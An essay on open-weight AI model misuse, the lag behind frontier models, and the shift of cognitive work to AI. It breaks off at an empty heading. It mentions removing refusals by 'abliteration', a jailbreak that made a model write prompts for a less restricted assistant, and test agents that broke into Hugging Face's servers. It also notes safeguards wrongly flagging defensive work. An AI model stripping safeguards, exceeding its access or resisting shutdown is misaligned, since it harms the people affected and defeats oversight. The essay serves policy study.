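# Misuse of open-weight AI models and the transition from human to AI cognitive power

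## Open-weight models, misuse and the shift of cognitive work to machines

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, change and share the model, and the developer cannot monitor or stop them. Some people will use such models to do harm. Many AI researchers and company heads also expect AI systems to take over most of the thinking work that humans now do, which raises a separate worry about who or what will hold power afterwards. Some writers treat the two worries as one problem, while others think that combining them makes both harder to understand.

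### What a downloader gets

A chatbot such as Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, runs on a program that does arithmetic with numbers called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts their count in the billions, and the largest models now have trillions. Each weight sets how much one part of a calculation counts towards the next. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the output becomes useful. The computing this requires is very expensive, but the result is a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

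Claude is a closed model, which means outsiders can use it only through a service that its developer or a licensed host runs. They send text to the company's computers and get text back, without access to the weights. The company can keep records, filter requests and close accounts.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with the code a programmer needs to read and rebuild it. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and the full training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave these out, so a downloader cannot reproduce the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because the download includes the weights, which are what a person needs to repurpose the model.

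Anyone who has a model's weights can run it privately, fine-tune it (train it a little further on examples of their choosing to change its behaviour), and remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with harm. These safeguards include trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Monitoring ends as soon as the model runs on someone else's machine, with nobody logging its use. Removing refusals takes slightly more work, and one popular method is called "abliteration". CBS News searched for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing models, and found more than 8,000 models. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else. They also stress that a developer can't reverse publication, because copies keep circulating.

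Licences do little to restrain people who download open-weight models. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Its two conditions concern money and branding. A company that sells access to the model and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. A stricter licence might not help much, since Chinese military users allegedly ignored Meta's licence, which forbade military use.

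Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people have the hardware to run it. The model has 2.8 trillion weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家 calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that these fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Even the compressed version is far too large for any home graphics card. A person who wants to misuse the strongest downloadable model therefore has to own or rent powerful hardware, or settle for a smaller and weaker model.

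### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Other strong models include GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek and MiMo-V2.6-Pro from the phone maker Xiaomi. Baidu published the weights of a cheaper model in November. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also offer open-weight models alongside the closed models they sell.

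How close open-weight models come to the frontier (the most capable models that exist at a given date) depends on the test. Moonshot's own results, reprinted by IT之家, give Kimi K3.1 Pro 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, Kimi scores 74.7 and Astra 100, partly because Moonshot deliberately removed cybersecurity data from Kimi's training. A developer chooses which of its own test results to show, so Moonshot's table probably makes Kimi look somewhat better than it is. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces a ranking by anonymous user votes for the week of 16 to 22 November, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro came 29th, behind its predecessor Kimi K3 in 22nd place. Such votes measure what people like, which is not the same as what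 a model can do. The open lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match an ability that a closed one already has, differs from one ability to another but is a matter of months rather than decades.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm. Three cases give the range.

A criminal uses a model to search a company's software for flaws and write code that exploits them, then steals the customer records. Someone who wants to spread a disease asks a model for the laboratory know-how they lack. A man uses an image model to make sexual pictures of children, some from ordinary photographs of real children.

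Kinds of misuse differ in how much they depend on a strong model. Generating sexual images of children does not require a frontier system, and the harm occurs as soon as an image exists. Computer intrusion gets worse as models get better at finding flaws. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and people to do the laboratory work, none of which text can supply. The right measure of a model's contribution is therefore its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what was already possible without it. A recipe available in any library adds little, even if it looks alarming. Marginal risk has to be assessed separately for each kind of misuse.

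Anthropic recently disclosed that users had used Claude for work that "could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported their accounts. CBS News notes that the company could detect this partly because Claude runs on systems it oversees. If those users had worked with a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no record of their activity to review.

In a loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Unlike misuse, this needs no human wrongdoer. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* also distinguishes the risk that advanced AI helps bad actors cause catastrophes from the risk that its goals go wrong and it becomes a security threat itself. An incident in 2026 came partway to a loss of control. While OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), the agents broke into Hugging Face's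 servers. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this, so it was not misuse, but people could still contain the agents, so control was not fully lost. Hugging Face then used open-weight models to investigate, because the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack.

The line between misuse and loss of control is not always clear. A person could download a model, remove its refusals and run it with instructions to spread and resist shutdown, which would begin as misuse and might end as loss of control. Jim Nightingale, a researcher at the security company Mindgard, raised a similar possibility after getting an older Kimi model to write a set of instructions for a second, less restricted assistant. He thought one such agent could in theory start a swarm of others, but he did not demonstrate this.

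### Cognitive power and the AGI transition

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but a workable one, from AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), is autonomous systems that perform most tasks as well as a human expert. The AGI transition, a phrase also used in *The Intelligence Curse*, is the period in which AI systems go from doing a small share of cognitive work to doing most of it. Different kinds of work can go through this transition years apart.

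To compare actors during such a period one needs some notion of how much thinking each can call on. Cognitive power is the amount of capable thinking work an actor can command. Roughly,

cognitive power = ability × number of copies × reach,

where ability is how well the model does the task, the number of copies is how many run at once, and reach is what those copies can act on: the internet, a bank account, a laboratory's robots. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, builds all three factors into his own definition of "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with every interface that a person working remotely would have, from a keyboard to internet access, and with enough computing power behind it to run millions of copies.

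The formula is a way of keeping track of the factors, and nobody has units for it. Multiplying them makes sense because a factor near zero makes the whole product small. Ten thousand brilliant copies of a model have very little power on a machine with no connection to anything. But multiplication also misleadingly suggests that more copies can always make up for missing ability, when they can do so only on tasks where more attempts help. If a model cannot find a certain flaw in a program at all, a thousand copies of it may not find the flaw either.

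*AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (Grace, 2026) gives the clearest account of why the quantity of thinking matters politically. Grace observes that until recently useful thinking came from human brains, which kept it scarce and fairly evenly spread, since everyone is born with one brain. The head of a large company might indirectly control a million times as much thinking as one brain provides, but ordinary people keep some of their own and use it to follow politics, bargain and look after themselves. AI lets an actor buy thinking in bulk. Grace also expects much of this new thinking to come in the form of agents with their own, unknown goals. She does not think either change alone would be likely to threaten extinction, but she worries about the combination, in which the new agents end up controlling most of the new cognitive labour.

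Two further terms describe ways people could lose out without any AI attack. Concentration of power means that a small group gains lasting control over others, here by controlling AI. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing human work. According to the essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, this would happen because replacing labour with AI gives society less incentive to care about humans and makes those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge.

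### How far the shift had gone by the end of 2026

The best figures concern one activity at one company, Anthropic's own AI research, and the company itself produced many of them.

Anthropic rates AI's involvement in its research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

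Claude also did the rating. One set of agents picked out about 15,000 research activities from internal messages and documents, another looked into how staff had done them, and a third assigned the levels. Vlădescu (2026) relays this from the Wall Street Journal in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*. A rise from 1% to 26% in half a year is probably too large to be rating error alone, but the exact figure deserves little trust.

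Running time is a second measure. In March 2026 the total running time of Anthropic's agents passed the working time of its employees, and by August the agents that staff directed personally were running six times as long as those staff worked. These figures come from an October company study, which the Russian site iXBT summarises in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Running time includes computing and tool use, and doesn't measure useful output. Staff also reported that checking results and coordinating work had become serious constraints, and in some teams reading everything the agents produced could have taken more than half the working week.

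An outside check came in November from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, which spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, but research as a whole plainly did not speed up that much. The two figures cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap, and people are poor judges of their own speed. Still, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

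Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make checking harder, but defended them by saying the details would help others go faster.

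Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. At the end of the month, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. Anthropic had just listed its shares, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can audit its claims about its own pace. The complaint is fair, though METR's estimate answers part of it.

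At one leading company, AI takes part in nearly all AI research, leads about a quarter of it and finishes none of it entirely alone. This work suits AI well because it happens mostly on computers and the people doing it know the tools especially well. The use of AI in law, medicine or government could be much further behind.

### What connects the two concerns

What can we learn from the harm done with today's downloadable models about a world in which AI does most cognitive work? The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...* criticises some forecasts of that world for leaving such models out.

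People have claimed several links between misuse of open-weight models and the transition to AI cognitive power. Frontier abilities reach downloadable models after a lag, so whatever drives the transition will eventually be available to anyone. Downloaded models add to the cognitive power of whoever runs them, and may speed up AI research. Once developers publish a model's weights, they no longer control its safeguards, and this applies to AGI as much as to a chatbot. Misuse seen now predicts misuse of stronger models. Defenders have limited time to prepare between learning of a dangerous ability and its becoming available to anyone. Open release spreads power more widely, while fear of misuse gives governments and companies a reason to centralise it. Early harm may warn people of the larger danger, or may draw their attention to the wrong one.

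## How frontier abilities reach downloadable models, and how late

Downloadable models have usually matched a closed model's new ability within months or, in slower cases, somewhat over a year. In one of the slower cases, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta's open-weight Llama-3-405B matched it more than a year later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* The gap was shorter for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI showed its first one in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the first really capable open-weight one, DeepSeek-R1, four months later. If this pattern holds, anyone with suitable hardware will soon be able to do what only a few laboratories can do today.

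### Four routes

The simplest route is cheaper training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the fall comes from AI chips, where the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The rest comes from better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result. For language models, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation needed halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13 months). Together, the two trends halve the cost of a given performance about every six months and cut it roughly 800-fold in five years, close to the factor of 1,000 that Kembery quotes from an American think tank.

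Published methods save other developers from repeating failed experiments. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change companies, and other groups having the same idea. Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment partly to keep methods from spreading through publication, though its co-founder Sam McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive, as ETV Bharat notes.

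A third route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Training on worked solutions is much cheaper than having the weaker model find them by trial and error. The developer needs an account with the stronger model's service but does not need access to its weights. Microsoft did something similar with its small Phi models, which it trained partly on textbook questions written by GPT-3.5. Kembery reports that the Phi models equalled or beat models about twice their size on benchmarks.

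Distillation can pass on only what appears in the stronger model's answers. British and American government testers found Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, far behind the leading American models at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. This would make sense if closed models had refused most requests of that kind, leaving few answers to learn from, but it remains a guess without Kimi K3's training data.

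Finally, a company can pay for the training and give the model away, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. The other routes help a second or third company build a strong model, but everyone else gets it only if that company publishes the weights. The open lag is therefore the time another developer needs to catch up plus any time it then waits before publishing. Theft could eliminate both delays, and Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

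### Why the largest investors meet new dangers first

Pilz and colleagues put the effect of falling costs into a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of computing operations, *H(i)*, and algorithms convert those operations into performance *p*:

p = A(H(i)).

Both *H* and *A* improve over time, so the same investment yields more performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The same performance also needs less investment each year, which they call the access effect. The improvements that let a small company train a model as good as last year's best also let the largest company train a better one, so abilities can spread widely while the leader stays ahead.

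Suppose an ability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train. If the cost halves about every six months, as the trends above imply, a company with $100 million can train an equally good model roughly 21 months later. A person with $10,000 has to wait eight or nine years. Meanwhile, the billion-dollar developer has developed new abilities that neither can reach.

Dangerous abilities should follow the same order. Most probably require high performance, so the few largest investors encounter them first and have some time to test their models, warn others and build defences. But Pilz and colleagues note that developers may miss a danger until the public has the model, and that a specialised model may need very little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year, and similar tools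 could help with designing biological weapons.

The basic model wrongly assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods and chips, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Leaders have lengthened their lead by raising their spending much faster than others (GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million), keeping methods to themselves, and sometimes designing their own chips. Publishing weights shortens the lead, because downloaders don't have to pay for training.

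The model also leaves out distillation, which could matter a great deal. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148, against 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one eleventh as much computation to train. If the computation needed halves every 8.4 months, an elevenfold saving should take nearly two and a half years, or a year and a half at the fast end of the confidence interval. Ordinary efficiency gains are too slow to explain a lag of less than six months. Distillation, borrowed methods and tuning for well-known tests could each account for part of the difference. The comparison is rough because Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative.

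### Measuring the lag

One can measure the open lag by finding when a closed model first performed as well as a good open-weight model. Epoch AI does this with its general index, and its *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates for particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of hacking skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the comparison with an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

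| Source | Abilities compared | Period or open-weight model | Open lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
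| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's 2026 figure is the average lag across the days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the closed frontier had not been clearly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

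That rule is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, still below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. The increase from three months to four is small compared with the effect of changing the rule.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran the models in simulated networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack without help. One of these attacks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude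 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

So the lag was longer on the longer tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan. The networks also had no one defending them.

The figures in the table differ partly because the groups measured different abilities and partly because they timed the lag differently. AISI and yaroslavvb count from the day an open model comes out, when it is most competitive. Epoch's average for the general index also includes the weeks when closed developers have released new models but no better open model has come out.

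The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that this effect almost doubles the lag, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The same analysis notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

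Open models can lag by only a few months and still not be close to the frontier. By yaroslavvb's count, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind because its score of 51 matched GPT-5.4's, but by then the closed model Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar verdict on hacking, judging that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

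It is hard to say whether the lag in hacking is growing. AISI's range had narrowed since 2025, but the institute warned that this did not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026. Epoch's longer figure from October would fit with slow copying of those jumps, but it comes from different tests, so the two results don't establish a trend. Overall, a reasonable estimate is that open models trail released closed models by four to seven months, with hacking towards the upper end and the lag on unfamiliar tasks probably longer.

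### What a lag of four months means when progress speeds up

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. One common measure of ability is the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every *D* months at the frontier, and that open models follow *L* months behind. Open models can then do today what the frontier could do *L* months ago, when the frontier had *L/D* fewer doublings behind it. Their task length as a share of the frontier's is

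2^(−L/D).

If open models trail the frontier by four months (L = 4) and the length of tasks that frontier models can do doubles every four months (D = 4), the best open model can do tasks half as long as the best closed model can. When the closed model can do 16-hour tasks, the open one can do 8-hour tasks. If progress speeds up so that D = 2 while L stays at 4, the open model can do only 4-hour tasks, a quarter as long. Defenders still have four months between the closed model and the open one, but the frontier now doubles twice in that time, so the abilities they have to prepare for change more.

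This calculation assumes that task length grows at a steady exponential rate and that open models follow the same path as frontier models, including any speed-up, after a constant delay. It also assumes that task length alone describes ability well enough. But if an attack takes six hours of skilled work, a model that can manage eight-hour tasks may be nearly as useful to a criminal as one that can manage 16-hour tasks. Defenders also get the full four months of warning only if they learn of the ability when the closed model first has it.

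The value of *D* is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate both the length of real work that AI can do and how fast that length is growing. Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's figures on its own research and finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

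OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows another rough check, at a lower success rate. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that task length at that success rate at least doubled in seven months. With a doubling time of seven months (D = 7) and a lag of four (L = 4), open models would handle tasks about two thirds as long as frontier models can, a smaller gap than the usual benchmark figures suggest. Better measurements may be hard to get. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

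### What could lengthen the lag

Every estimate in the table compares open models with closed models that outsiders can test. If laboratories keep their best models to themselves, open models are further behind the true frontier than these estimates suggest, and METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that the company does this. According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's speed-up are unreleased models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. If the best public model is three months behind the best internal one, an open model that is four months behind the best public model is seven months behind the true frontier.

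Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it. If the speed-up depends on an AI model that Anthropic has not released, a rival may therefore be unable to catch up just by buying chips. The internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, though thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support that account.

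METR's estimate is uncertain. Infobae notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis put the speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors, in which case the lag between frontier and open-weight models should grow.

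How much the lag would grow depends on whether open developers speed up as well. Suppose the frontier starts to move 1.9 times as fast while open developers, who are four months behind, keep their old pace. After a year, open models have made twelve months of progress at that pace, which puts them eight months past the frontier's starting point. The frontier reached the same level after about 4.2 months (8 ÷ 1.9), so the lag has grown to nearly eight months. This is an extreme case, because open developers also use AI in their research and can buy access to closed models.

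The lag could also grow if developers stop publishing weights, which China's draft export rules have made a more pressing possibility. Kembery wrote in 2024 that giving away a frontier model along with its training data would be "financial suicide". Several Chinese companies have since published the weights of models close to the frontier, but not of all their models. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service, although Alibaba has published the weights of many other Qwen models. If all the companies just behind the frontier withheld their weights, a few more of them would still gain each new ability, but a downloadable version could be delayed indefinitely.

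### What could shorten it

Distillation shortens the catch-up time once a closed model is on sale, because any customer can collect its answers as training data. A laboratory that keeps a model internal prevents outsiders from distilling it until release, and also hides how far ahead it is. After release, open developers may close much of the gap quickly, at least for the abilities that show up in ordinary answers.

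Automated AI research could also help developers who are behind the frontier. Kembery describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models find more efficient algorithms and so reduce the computation anyone needs for a dangerous ability. This depends on other developers getting the algorithms. If companies keep them secret, others would still get some of them through leaks and independent discovery.

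Some abilities also reach a ceiling, beyond which further improvement makes little practical difference. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. After that point, the leading developer gains almost nothing from a better model, while others continue to catch up. Harmful uses can have ceilings too: making sexual images of children does not require a frontier system, and downloadable models have already caught up for this use.

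## How much cognitive work downloaded models add, and whether they speed up AI progress

Downloading a model's weights gives a person its abilities, but how much cognitive power they gain depends on how many copies their chips can run. Even a model's own developer can run short of chips. In July 2026 Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights a week later, so that organisations with their own chips could run the model.

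An attacker can do a lot with little computing power. Searching one company's software for flaws might take a few copies of a model running for a few days. An AGI transition needs far more, because millions of copies would have to run continuously to do most of a society's thinking. Today's chatbots spend most of their time waiting for a person's next instruction, according to 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). A "digital employee" working a 40-hour week on its own would use much more computing power than a chatbot.

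### How many copies a set of chips can run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, a model does roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every weight it uses. Dividing the operations that a set of chips can do by the operations that one copy needs gives the number of copies:

copies = usable operations per second / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy).

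A model's parameters are essentially its weights, and its active parameters are those it uses for a given token. Many large models don't use most of their weights for any given token. One example is Mistral Large 4, which has been downloadable since 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has about a trillion parameters and 128 specialised parts called experts. It uses only four of these, plus one shared expert, for each token, so about 52 billion parameters are active.

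Suppose someone runs the model on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Each chip can do at most about 4.5 quadrillion operations a second when every number takes up one byte. Software rarely gets near that peak, so assume that a third of it is usable, which gives the whole server 12 quadrillion. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads, the server can run

12 × 10^15 / (2 × 52 × 10^9 × 50) ≈ 2,300 copies.

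A cluster of 200,000 such chips is 25,000 times as large and can run about 58 million.

The weights fit on the server, since at one byte each they fill about a terabyte and the eight chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Kimi K3, which is about the size of K3.1 Pro, fits only in compressed form. Dell's catalogue page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a server with B300 chips as suitable hardware. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. That is twice as many as Mistral Large 4, so by the same formula the server can run half as many copies.

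But 2,300 is an upper bound, because the chips also need time to read from memory. They have to read the weights again for every new token, though one reading can serve all the copies at once. When many copies run together, they use nearly all the experts at each step, so the chips read the full terabyte. At 50 tokens a second, this takes up 50 of the roughly 64 terabytes that eight B300s can read per second. The remaining 14 are available for reading the data each copy stores about the text it has processed so far. If that data fills two gigabytes (a guess for a fairly long task), reading it 50 times a second takes 100 gigabytes per second for each copy, so the server can run about 140 copies instead of 2,300. At 25 tokens a second it could run around 650, which would fill its memory.

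At 140 copies per server, the large cluster runs 3.5 million copies rather than 58 million. Its limit is probably between these figures, because a large cluster can spread the experts over many more chips and so spend less of its time rereading weights.

Meeting an attacker's needs costs far less than meeting a society's. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, the eight-chip server costs about $2,900 for three days, which a small criminal group could easily afford. The cluster costs almost $9 billion a year. Publishing the weights does not change either cost.

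A copy is also not equivalent to a worker, since it may write 50 tokens a second and still fail at the job. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed compares costs instead of counting copies, and estimates that half an hour on one H100, an older Nvidia chip, replaces about an hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, 200,000 H100s running day and night do the work of about 1.7 million full-time experts. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates tens of millions for OpenAI's hardware, but only on a narrow set of tasks. For comparison, roughly 160 million people have jobs in the United States. The restriction to tasks that models can already do matters more than the gap between the two estimates, because a model that can do only part of a job still needs someone to do the rest.

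These numbers will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continues, $2,900 will buy next year what now costs nearly $38,000. An attacker who needs only today's level of ability will soon be able to afford far more copies than they can use. Cheaper copies help the AGI transition only with work that models can do well enough.

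### How much work open-weight models already do

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the token requests OpenRouter received from America in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) gives 69.1% for users worldwide in one week of mid-2026, counting only requests that name a particular model.

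Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts OpenRouter's volume at about 250 trillion tokens a month, or nearly 100 million a second. If models wrote all of these tokens at 50 a second, almost two million copies would be running continuously, over a million of them copies of open-weight models. The real number is much lower because the total includes text that models read, which they process far faster than they write.

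OpenRouter's users are unusual, however, because people who want Claude or GPT can go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, while people who want an open-weight model often need someone to host it. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that the service handles only 1–2% of the world's tokens, and that Google's AI search summaries use far more. The estimate is only a rough guide, since it comes from a digest of a technology talk show and dates from February. Even so, it means that the 60% can't be taken as a share of all American AI use.

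Other measures put open-weight models' share much lower. *Kimi*, by the venture capital firm Wing, cites an estimate that companies ran 89% of their AI workloads on closed models at the end of 2025. Wing also reports figures from the web company Vercel, which runs a service similar to OpenRouter. Open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens on that service but under 4% of spending, which implies that a token from a closed model cost about ten times as much on average. Their share of tokens had nearly tripled in two months, so the 89% estimate is probably out of date.

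All these sources miss models that people run on their own machines. Two committees of the US House of Representatives warned in a report, quoted by Uren, that data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Committee on Homeland Security, one of the two, explains that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support and that the delivery company DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. The committees learned the details by asking the companies.

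Token counts are also a poor measure of how demanding the work is. Sacra describes developers moving easier tasks to cheap open-weight models and keeping expensive closed ones for the rest. Much of the work would also be done without open-weight models. If Airbnb could not download a model, it would presumably pay for a closed one or employ more people. Open-weight models add cognitive work only where their lower price or greater flexibility leads someone to do work they would otherwise have left undone. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, so there is probably a fair amount of this added work, but no source measures it.

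These figures are even less informative about misuse, because a criminal who wants to stay out of a hosting company's records will use a private machine. A single server can run over a hundred copies of a model, so serious misuse could occur without visibly changing the totals.

### What other developers learn from published weights

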